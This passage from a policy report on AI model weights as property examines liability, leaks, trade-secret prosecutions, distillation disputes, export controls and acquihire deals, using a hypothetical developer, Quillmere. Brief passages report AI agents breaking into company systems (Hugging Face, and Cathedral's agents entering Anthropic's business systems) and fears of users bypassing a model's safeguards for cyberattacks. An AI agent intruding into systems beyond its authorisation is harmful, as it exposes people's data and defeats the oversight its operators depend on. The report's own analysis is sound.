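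Suing the maker of the faulty product has milder effects. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending lawsuits over one type of device, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Applications recovered soon afterwards, patenting did not slow, and devices released during and after the lawsuits were less often linked to deaths and injuries. Companies that face lawsuits may differ from those that don't in other ways, but the results held when Galasso and Luo used regulatory changes that made lawsuits more or less likely.

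Earlier studies even found that higher liability was associated with more innovation. In the 1980s, large US companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and states that reduced doctors' liability later saw fewer medical device patents. Liability therefore seems to harm innovation most when it falls on a supplier that earns almost nothing from the risky use.

### Cheap copies and short lives

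The ease of copying model weights matters most when applying the evidence on jobs. A factory that buys more presses needs more people to run them, but an insurer that doubles its use of a Quillmere agent needs more chips and no more claims clerks. The finding that firms adding machines also add operators therefore probably doesn't apply. The effect of growth on jobs might still apply, because if cheaper claims handling lets the insurer cut its premiums and sell more policies, it will need more of the people whose work the agent can't do. How many depends on how much customers respond to lower premiums, and a mature insurance market may not grow much.

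Model weights are cheap to copy, so secrecy is also worth more to a developer than to a soap maker, and stronger secrecy law might raise research by more than the 3 per cent Png estimated. But developers already keep hosted weights secret and can rarely patent them, so stronger protection would mainly change what they publish. If it led them to release fewer open weights and technical reports, other researchers would lose material they now build on, which is what worries Ganglmair and Reimers.

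Delaying the tax deduction raises the cost of $100 of research by the same percentage whether the result lasts one year or twenty. But because a developer has to replace its models every year or two, a change in tax rules would affect it much sooner than a company that earns its income from an old drug patent.

Accounting errors are more likely when an asset has a short useful life. Nearly all the Japanese companies that capitalised research gave it a useful life of five years, but they wrote off so much early that Motohashi and colleagues put its effective life at about 3.6 years. A developer that overestimated the useful life of its weights in the same way would record its profit too early, as in the two-year version of Amodei's example.

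### Few developers, and harm to outsiders

The studies average over dozens or hundreds of companies, but only a handful train the largest models. A rule's effect on them could depend on one chief executive's plans, or on whether one company can raise money that year. Competition can also distort comparisons between companies. In 1980 the accounting researcher Mark Wolfson pointed out that companies untouched by the expensing rule might change their own research in response to affected rivals. If a tax rule made Quillmere cancel a training run, a competitor might win its customers and spend more. Comparing the two companies would then overstate the fall in total research.

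The implant case is a closer parallel because DuPont's position resembles a model developer's. It sold a general-purpose material to many industries and couldn't control what customers did with it. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might withdraw from risky uses.

Their model shows when this happens. Suppose the values medical customers place on a task are spread evenly between nothing and $1, and running its model costs Quillmere nothing. Quillmere earns most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of them. If each task adds 40 cents of expected liability, the best price is 70 cents and only 30 per cent buy. If the expected liability is more than $1, Quillmere would lose money at any price customers would pay, so it stops serving medical customers, including those who would have used the model safely.

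Quillmere would have less reason than DuPont to leave the medical market if medicine were a large part of its sales. It could also refuse only the riskiest requests, whereas DuPont couldn't control which implants its polymer was used in. A developer of open weights can neither withdraw copies it has already released nor refuse requests made to them, so its main protection would be to stop publishing new ones.

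An exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers of implant materials is harder to justify for developers of model weights. DuPont's polymer was an ordinary material, and the implant maker decided how to use it. When the fault lies in an agent's weights, exempting the developer would remove liability from the company best able to fix it.

The studies also offer little evidence about harm to people outside the sale. Patients and their doctors choose devices, so a maker with a bad safety record can lose business even if nobody sues. Hugging Face hadn't bought the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay extra to protect it. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the incentive for safety here than it did for medical devices.

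Liability law may not compensate victims when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Vitek went bankrupt five months after regulators told it to warn surgeons, which is why its patients turned to DuPont. If a start-up built a dangerous agent on Quillmere's weights and then failed, the victims would probably turn to Quillmere. If the law had exempted Quillmere, they would have nobody left to sue unless the start-up had been required to carry insurance.

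## What leaks, thefts and open releases show about security and deployment

Few cases are publicly known of a developer losing control of its weights, and the two clearest ended without damages or a conviction. Prosecutors have had more success against an engineer who copied technical documents, but his employer could not recover what it had lost. Since then, the US government has increasingly treated models as technology whose export it can block. That classification affects deployment more directly than accounting or tax classifications do.

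### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the files to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download a copy. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that helped people get the files, but no court decided whether Meta held copyright in the weights. Two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse.

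Outsiders quickly built on LLaMA. A Stanford team retrained the smallest version for less than $600, using answers from an OpenAI model. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that let most businesses use it for free. It is hard to tell how much the leak influenced that decision.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted weights on Hugging Face for a model that performed suspiciously like one of Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. He suggested that the user credit Mistral, and didn't demand that they remove the file.

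The Mistral leak came from a customer authorised to have the file. LLaMA probably leaked in a similar way, since Meta had sent it to many researchers. A developer that sells only hosted access avoids this risk, though it still has to trust its own staff and suppliers.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them to train large models, and the case did not concern model weights. While still at Google, Ding was founding a company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

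In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts, but upheld the trade secret counts. Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). That is not a complete defence, because the offence is taking a secret with the intention that someone other than its owner will profit.

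Each remaining count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

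The government then sanctioned Ding's company and four investment entities on 19 October under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that a Beijing venture capital firm had given Ding's company seed money in return for a stake. China objected strongly, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

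More than three years passed between Ding's last uploads and his sentence. Chip designs and data-centre software may still be useful after that long, but weights from April 2023 would have been obsolete. If someone stole a model, a criminal case this slow could deter other thieves but would do little to protect the developer's sales.

### A stolen machine and a copied file

The law of theft developed around objects that only one person can have at a time. The table compares stealing a machine from Quillmere with copying its 800-gigabyte weights file.

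| | Stolen machine | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| How the owner finds out | The machine is missing | The file is still there, so only access records or a suspicious product reveal the copying |
| What the owner can still do | Nothing that needs the machine | Everything it did before |
| Getting it back | Police can return the machine | The thief can hand over one copy and keep another |
| Measuring the loss | The price of a replacement | Lost sales, the thief's gains or a reasonable licence fee |
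| If it passes to many people | Only one of them can have it | The secret may be lost for good |

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reflects some of these differences. It lets a judge forbid someone from using a secret, award damages for the owner's loss and the thief's gain, and in extreme cases order officials to seize property before the secret spreads. Speed matters most, because an order against one engineer and one new employer on the first day might save nearly all the value of Quillmere's weights. No order can reach everyone once thousands of people have downloaded the file.

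A judge may also have to decide what to do about models that someone built from a stolen copy. One option is to order their deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. That works when the company is identifiable and keeps its models on its own servers, so it would not have worked for the models derived from LLaMA.

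### The autumn 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both had security incidents in autumn 2026, and neither company reported losing weights. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported in October, in *OpenAI employee arrested...*, that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

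In the same month, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's October report *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

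These statements are some evidence that developers guard their weights more closely than their office systems. But they come from the companies themselves, and copying weights leaves the original in place, so a finding of "no sign" of access is only as reliable as the company's records.

### Whether recording weights would protect them

Some people argue that companies would guard weights better if they recorded them as assets, as they do machines. A balance-sheet figure would give directors and auditors a reason to ask who can copy the file. With that figure recorded, US rules on internal controls and on impairment could in principle lead to better security.

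Since 1977 US law has required listed companies to keep internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that people have access to assets only with management's authorisation, and that the company regularly compares its records with its existing assets. The access requirement is not expressly limited to recorded assets, but the comparison only makes sense for recorded ones. If Quillmere recorded its weights and checked once a year that it still had them, it would pass the check even if a rival had stolen a copy.

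The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried to extend these rules to cybersecurity. In 2024 the printing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million to settle a case over its response to a cyberattack, which the SEC treated partly as a failure to control access to assets. The SEC had made a similar claim in 2023 against the software company SolarWinds, whose products Russian hackers had compromised. It argued that the company's source code was among its most important assets. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the claim in 2024, holding that the law covers financial accounting and not security in general. His reasoning didn't depend on whether the code was on the balance sheet, so the result would probably be the same for model weights recorded there.

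Managers of listed companies must also report each year on controls over their financial statements, including controls to prevent or promptly detect unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect those statements. Recording model weights as an asset could make a difference here. If OpenAI had capitalised $1 billion of training costs, its auditors would have some reason to ask what could make the asset worthless, whereas a theft of unrecorded weights would leave the balance sheet unchanged.

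Impairment would add little pressure. Under US rules, a company tests software for impairment when events suggest that the company may not recover the recorded cost. It first compares that cost with the cash it expects from the software and related assets. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Quillmere records its weights at $15 million and expects a markup of $140 million over the cost of its chips. If a thief takes a tenth of its customers, Quillmere loses $14 million of markup but writes nothing down, because it still expects far more than $15 million. If the weights become public and the markup disappears, the write-down is at most $15 million. A company that never recorded its weights has nothing to write down.

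Under the accounting tests, Quillmere is more likely to capitalise its $200,000 claims model than most of the $100 million training run. A security team that ranked files by balance-sheet value might therefore wrongly protect the claims model first.

The claim that accounting leads developers to spend too little on security therefore seems weak, though no study tests it directly. Quillmere already has a $140 million reason to keep its weights secret, and it loses trade secret protection if it doesn't take reasonable steps to do so. But neither the balance sheet nor trade secret law gives it a reason to consider harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with stolen weights. If developers do spend too little on security, that missing incentive is a likelier cause than their accounting.

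### Disclosing a theft

US disclosure rules already cover model weights that a company has not recorded as an asset. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Smaller companies had until June 2024 to comply. The SEC's definition of an incident includes unauthorised events on a company's systems that endanger the confidentiality of information there, whether or not the information has a recorded value. An employee copying the weights without permission would probably count as an incident.

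The theft of Quillmere's only model would plainly be material, but the theft of an old model might not be for a company as large as Google. The four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material, although it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, as it might well do after the theft of a powerful model.

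Private companies have no such duty. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year later. Anthropic was still private when Cathedral got into its systems. California's frontier AI act requires both listed and private developers to report some incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

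### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation causes some of the same commercial harm as a leak, without anyone taking the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At the prices and lengths assumed earlier for Quillmere's competitor, 16 million exchanges would cost about $125,000, although the actual exchanges were probably longer.

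EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an advisory of 8 September in which the US National Security Agency and others accused six companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Neither disclosure measures how much Chinese developers as a whole depend on distillation. An accusation that a company collected answers from a model does not show how much of its own model's ability came from them.

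Responses to distillation have so far been mostly technical and political. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of earlier exchanges and separated its models more strictly. At that point the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Foreign organisations on that list need special permission to receive American goods. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but that it is harder to stop rivals from buying conversations from third parties. China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

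Distillation also weakens chip restrictions, since developers can make up for some missing computing power by drawing on American models, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the Commerce Department still introduced another chip rule in November, while American developers were restricting access to their models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

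This approach makes sense because information spreads easily. The US can't take back answers that Moonshot has already collected, but it can try to stop Moonshot from using particular chips. However, the same restrictions affect developers that never distilled anything.

### Weights as controlled technology

Export controls govern who may receive a technology rather than who owns it. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied them to model weights for the first time. Its rule, published in the Federal Register, added a category to the US control list. As BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains, companies would need permission to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to many countries. Developers from the US and certain allies could send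 their own weights to most places without permission, and those storing the most advanced models abroad would have to meet security conditions.

Those conditions would have done directly what supporters of capitalising weights hope accounting will do. They applied because of what the model might enable someone to do, regardless of its recorded value. Using computing as a measure was a weakness, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from fewer operations.

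The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published ones, so it could reward publication. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a foreign developer using American-controlled chips could escape the controls on its weights by publishing them. The exemption for published weights is still hard to avoid, because a government can't usefully license the export of a file that anyone can already download.

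In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It never completed the withdrawal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue exports made now.

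### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the 2025 rule, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including those Anthropic employed, could access two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

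In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the reported technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

Commerce regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a worldwide restriction on every foreign national was unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies another departure from past practice. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives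 no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving someone a model's answers counts as releasing its technology. The Commerce Department could argue that it does, because a customer can use the answers for distillation. But under export rules, giving compiled software to a foreign national in the US isn't a release, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. Giving someone access to the weights probably is a release. According to an article in Just Security, someone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or study it.

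That distinction seems right for most purposes, but it does not remove the government's concern, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack may need only the model's answers. Controlling weights does nothing about a hosted model whose safeguards fail. The better objection to the letter is that Commerce used a law about transferring technology to address misuse.

A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government began to retreat before any ruling. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (letter quoted by Tech Policy Press). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable was available again worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic promised to give federal agencies its most advanced models to test before release. The Center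 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing.

Governments classify the same hosted access to a model in different ways. The US Treasury taxes it as a service, EU liability law treats it as a product, and the US Commerce Department treated it as an export of technology for two weeks.

### Hosting or publishing

Trade secret law favours hosting a model over publishing its weights, because publication ends the secret and leaves the developer with only a licence of doubtful strength. How much money the developer loses by publishing depends on its competitors. In the earlier example, Quillmere earns $140 million because nobody else has a comparable model. If a rival published weights that customers valued at only five cents less per task, Quillmere's markup couldn't exceed five cents, or $10 million on 200 million tasks, even if its own weights never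 leaked.

At that point, publishing might be worth more to Quillmere than secrecy, if it brought in more than $10 million from support contracts, customised versions or its own hosting service. We would therefore expect leading companies to host their models and those slightly behind to publish their weights. This roughly matches the present market, where the strongest models are American and hosted, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

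A report of 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies of all sizes are adopting Chinese open weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's November article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report argues for restrictions, so the chairs had some reason to stress how far adoption has gone. The examples show that some American companies use Chinese open weights, but not what share of American AI use those weights represent.

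Adoption doesn't necessarily bring the developer revenue. An American company that runs K3 on its own chips may pay Moonshot nothing. Moonshot still gains a reputation and a supply of programmers who know its models, and it asks large hosts to pay under its licence. But Moonshot can't measure well how much others run its models, and cloud companies and chip owners get part of the benefit.

Customers have security reasons both for and against using downloadable weights. The House chairs consider Chinese weights a security risk, warn that removing them later would take years and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A foreign company that lost access to Fable overnight in June might prefer downloaded weights that no government can switch off, but it would give up the developer's monitoring and updates and have to secure the model itself.

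A developer also cannot undo publication, but it can host a model first and publish the weights later. If Quillmere is unsure whether its model could help someone carry out a serious attack, it therefore has a good reason to start with hosting, even if publishing would earn more. Liability could favour publishing, because the EU exempts some non-commercial open releases from product claims. The choice would have little effect on Quillmere's accounts or tax return, since it has already expensed or deducted most of the cost of training.

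## What licensing deals and staff transfers show about ownership

A large company can get a start-up's model and engineers without buying the start-up, by paying for a licence to the weights and offering the engineers jobs. The start-up keeps its weights, because the large company only takes a copy, but it may have nobody left who can train the next model. Lawyers can describe such a deal as the purchase of a business, a licence of intellectual property or a round of hiring, and competition authorities and accountants don't always choose the same description.

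### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the 70 employees of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own models and built a chatbot called Pi. The hires included two of Inflection's founders, one of whom, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports that Microsoft agreed to pay $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

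The licence was non-exclusive. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports that Microsoft could reuse Inflection's intellectual property and sell it through its cloud service, while Inflection could still sell it to other cloud companies. According to the news site The Decoder, the fee looked excessive on those terms because Inflection's models couldn't compete with those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Microsoft told the British competition authority that it took the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. On that account, the licence mainly served the hiring. The $650 million comes to more than $9 million for each of the 70 employees.

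Inflection used the fee to pay investors. Maginative reports that investors in the first major round received 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in a later $1.3 billion round received 1.1 times. If the fee was the only source of money, not everyone in the later round can have received that much, because 1.1 times $1.3 billion is more than twice what Microsoft paid. Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* quotes an insider's higher estimate of the total cost, and all these sums come from leaks.

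Inflection kept its weights and its name but turned to business customers. With far fewer staff, it tried to offload computing capacity and sought a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, according to Daily Maverick.

### Whether a team is an enterprise

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so buying equipment alone doesn't count. In the leading case, Eurotunnel bought ships from the liquidated ferry operator SeaFrance, and many of the former crew went back to work on them. In 2015 the Supreme Court agreed with the competition authority that Eurotunnel had acquired an enterprise. The test is whether the parts, because they had worked together before, give the buyer more than it could get by buying them separately.

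The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied this test to an AI developer in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft argued that it had bought only "factors of production". Each employee had chosen to resign and accept a separate offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

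The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could start on similar consumer products at once. It considered the team and its know-how enough to count as an enterprise. The licence reinforced that conclusion, which didn't depend on access to Inflection's computing clusters. The transfer was so complete that Microsoft had to lend some of the engineers back temporarily to support Inflection.

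The CMA also reasoned that models become obsolete so quickly that the rights in them are unlikely to stay valuable without a team to keep developing them. This seems right for a company trying to compete at the frontier, but it is too strong as a claim about every use, since Inflection still planned to sell access to its existing model.

The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Microsoft's share of British visits to chatbot websites, counting OpenAI's ChatGPT, was above 25 per cent and Inflection increased it. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered a staff transfer of this kind before. By contrast, the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) concluded that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, in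 which Microsoft made a small investment and hired no team, did not qualify for review.

### Character.AI and Groq

In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's models, rehired its two founders and hired about 30 of its 130 staff. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion, and Character.AI used much of the money to buy out its investors. This looks more like a licence than the Inflection deal does, because most of the staff stayed and the app kept running. However, Character.AI later stopped training its own large models. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid merger review.

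A licence also leaves the start-up's legal liabilities with the start-up, whereas a buyer of the whole company takes them on. This protected Google only partly, since Megan Garcia sued both Google and the start-up whose technology it had licensed over her son's death.

Nvidia's deal with Groq in December 2025 concerned chip designs, not weights, but Nvidia's published accounts make it the best-documented of the three. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), it bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products, but it accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business. It recorded $2.5 billion of technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Wages normally create no asset, but here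 goodwill made up about 85 per cent of the recorded price. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, which covers the same quarter, mentions spending on "an intellectual property license".

These descriptions can all be correct, because accounting rules count an organised team with the right inputs as a business even if no shares change hands. The CMA reasoned similarly about Inflection.

Nvidia recorded a price of about $17 billion, while US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the deal at $20 billion. Staff pay may explain the difference, since accounting rules treat payments that depend on people staying in their jobs as wages rather than part of the price.

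### US merger review

American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that US companies must notify the authorities of large mergers in advance only if the buyer acquires voting shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one normally doesn't. The buyer gives up little by accepting a non-exclusive licence if the start-up has lost the people who could make use of the rights it keeps.

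The Federal Trade Commission began examining these deals in January 2026, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies believe they don't have to file, and that completed deals are hard to unwind. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes officials' concern that a large company can weaken a young competitor without buying it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have asked the agencies to block or reverse any such deal that breaks antitrust law. They also cite Meta, which paid more than $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

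The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review and has sent the company a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia says the deal shows the American system working as designed. Stanciuc argues in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) that the government's main obstacle is that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. Fines are possible, but a forced reversal is unlikely. The goodwill in Nvidia's accounts should help the government argue that Nvidia in effect took over a business, though antitrust law doesn't have to follow the accounts.

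### What each label changes

The table compares three ways in which a larger company could acquire Quillmere's model and team under US rules.

| | Buying the company's shares | Licensing the weights | Hiring the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Required for large deals | Usually not, if non-exclusive | Not for hiring alone |
| Who receives the money | All shareholders, including staff with shares | Quillmere, which decides what to pass on | The people hired |
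| Tax on the recipients | Shareholders pay on their gain | Quillmere pays first, then its shareholders | Staff pay income tax of up to 37% |
| Buyer's tax deduction | Normally none | Yearly for a yearly fee, or over 15 years if the deal amounts to buying a business | As it pays the staff |
| Buyer's accounts | Weights at fair value, and goodwill | An asset, with goodwill if the deal amounts to buying a business | An expense as the staff work |

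Suppose the price is $250 million, investors put $100 million into Quillmere and it has $100 million of unused tax losses. If the investors sell their shares, they pay 20 per cent tax on a gain of $150 million and keep $220 million. If Quillmere licenses the weights instead, it pays $31.5 million of corporation tax and uses the rest to buy out the investors, who keep about $195 million after their own tax. But the buyer can then deduct the price over 15 years, which saves it tax worth about $31 million today at an 8 per cent discount rate. Taken together, the two sides therefore have little tax reason to prefer either route. Pension funds and other investors that pay no tax on gains would favour a share sale more strongly than taxed investors.

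Whether a deal is called a licence or a takeover matters most to employees whom the buyer doesn't hire. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the roughly 250 staff stayed behind, and many stood to receive little. In an ordinary takeover, those with vested shares would have been paid alongside the investors. Days after the Google deal, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and promised every employee a share of the proceeds.

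### Weights as collateral and in insolvency

Lenders can legally accept weights as security. US law lets a borrower pledge almost any property, including trade secrets, and companies often pledge patents. The economist William Mann found that 38 per cent of US companies with patents had pledged them at some point by 2013.

Weights make poorer collateral than patents because they lose value faster and depend on secrecy. If Quillmere defaulted, the lender would have to keep the file secret while the engineers who could copy it were leaving, whereas a patent remains enforceable after it is published. Over a five-year loan, the lender would also have to expect a rival to publish a nearly equal model, which could wipe out most of what Quillmere earns from its weights.

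Chips lose value too, but a lender can repossess them and rent them to someone else. This helps explain why investors lent up to $34.5 billion against racks of chips for Anthropic. Lenders to start-ups often take a claim on everything except intellectual property, and have borrowers promise not to pledge their intellectual property to anyone else.

Cash is even easier to seize. Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app building, collapsed in May 2025 after its lender Viola Credit took $37 million from its accounts. Builder.ai didn't develop large models, so the case shows how a lender to an AI company can protect itself, but not what weights would sell for.

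When a company becomes insolvent, the person winding it up can sell the weights, perhaps with the code and data. Several buyers could each take a copy, but one would probably pay more to have the only copy, which requires everyone else to delete theirs. An earlier licence can make an exclusive sale impossible. If Inflection had gone bankrupt, for example, a buyer would have got models that Microsoft already had.

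US bankruptcy law also protects licensees. If a bankrupt company cancels a licence of trade secrets, patents or copyrights, the licensee can keep using what it already had as long as it keeps paying, but it can't demand updates. A customer that only had hosted access probably has no such right, because it bought a service, and it would lose the model when the servers shut down.

### Whether ownership is concentrating

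One set of weights can serve every customer, so a leading developer can spread its training costs over more sales than its rivals can. Its markup then pays for a larger training run, and it can hire the team of any promising start-up. On this argument, exclusive control of a nonrival asset leads to ownership by a few firms.

The evidence on sales partly supports this. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025. But between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 per cent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Company revenues shifted in the same direction. Anthropic took in about a third as much as OpenAI in 2025, then more in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI had in all of 2025.

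This fits the reply that weights become obsolete too fast to secure a lasting lead. Open weights also limit what the leaders can charge. Nvidia reported that companies running open models on its newer chips had cut their AI costs to as little as a tenth. Nvidia sells those chips, so this is probably a best case, but open models do give customers an alternative.

But falling prices for model use don't necessarily spread ownership, because the money may go to the owners or makers of chips. Nvidia made a profit of $120 billion on revenue of $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that it spent more than $70 billion in cash on deals that year, including shares in its own partners and customers. By late April, Nvidia (2026) held $42.3 billion of stakes that had no public market, mainly in private companies.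 Ownership of the best model therefore seems less secure than the argument assumes, but chips give a few companies a stronger position than weights do.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. Slowing down could make AI safer, but it could also give the current leaders more time to earn money from their existing models.

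### Public stakes and public models

Some proposals would give the public a share of AI companies. Sanders's bill would take a one-time 50 per cent stake in the largest ones, and Korinek and Lockwood favour public investment funds. Alaska's Permanent Fund is a working precedent. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The US government has also taken direct stakes in companies, including about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

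A fund of AI shares would have little to pay out at first. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, so a fund that owned half the company would have had no profit to share. A fund that owned half of Nvidia could have paid each American about $175 from last year's profit, but only if Nvidia had paid all of that profit out. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then give up future gains on them.

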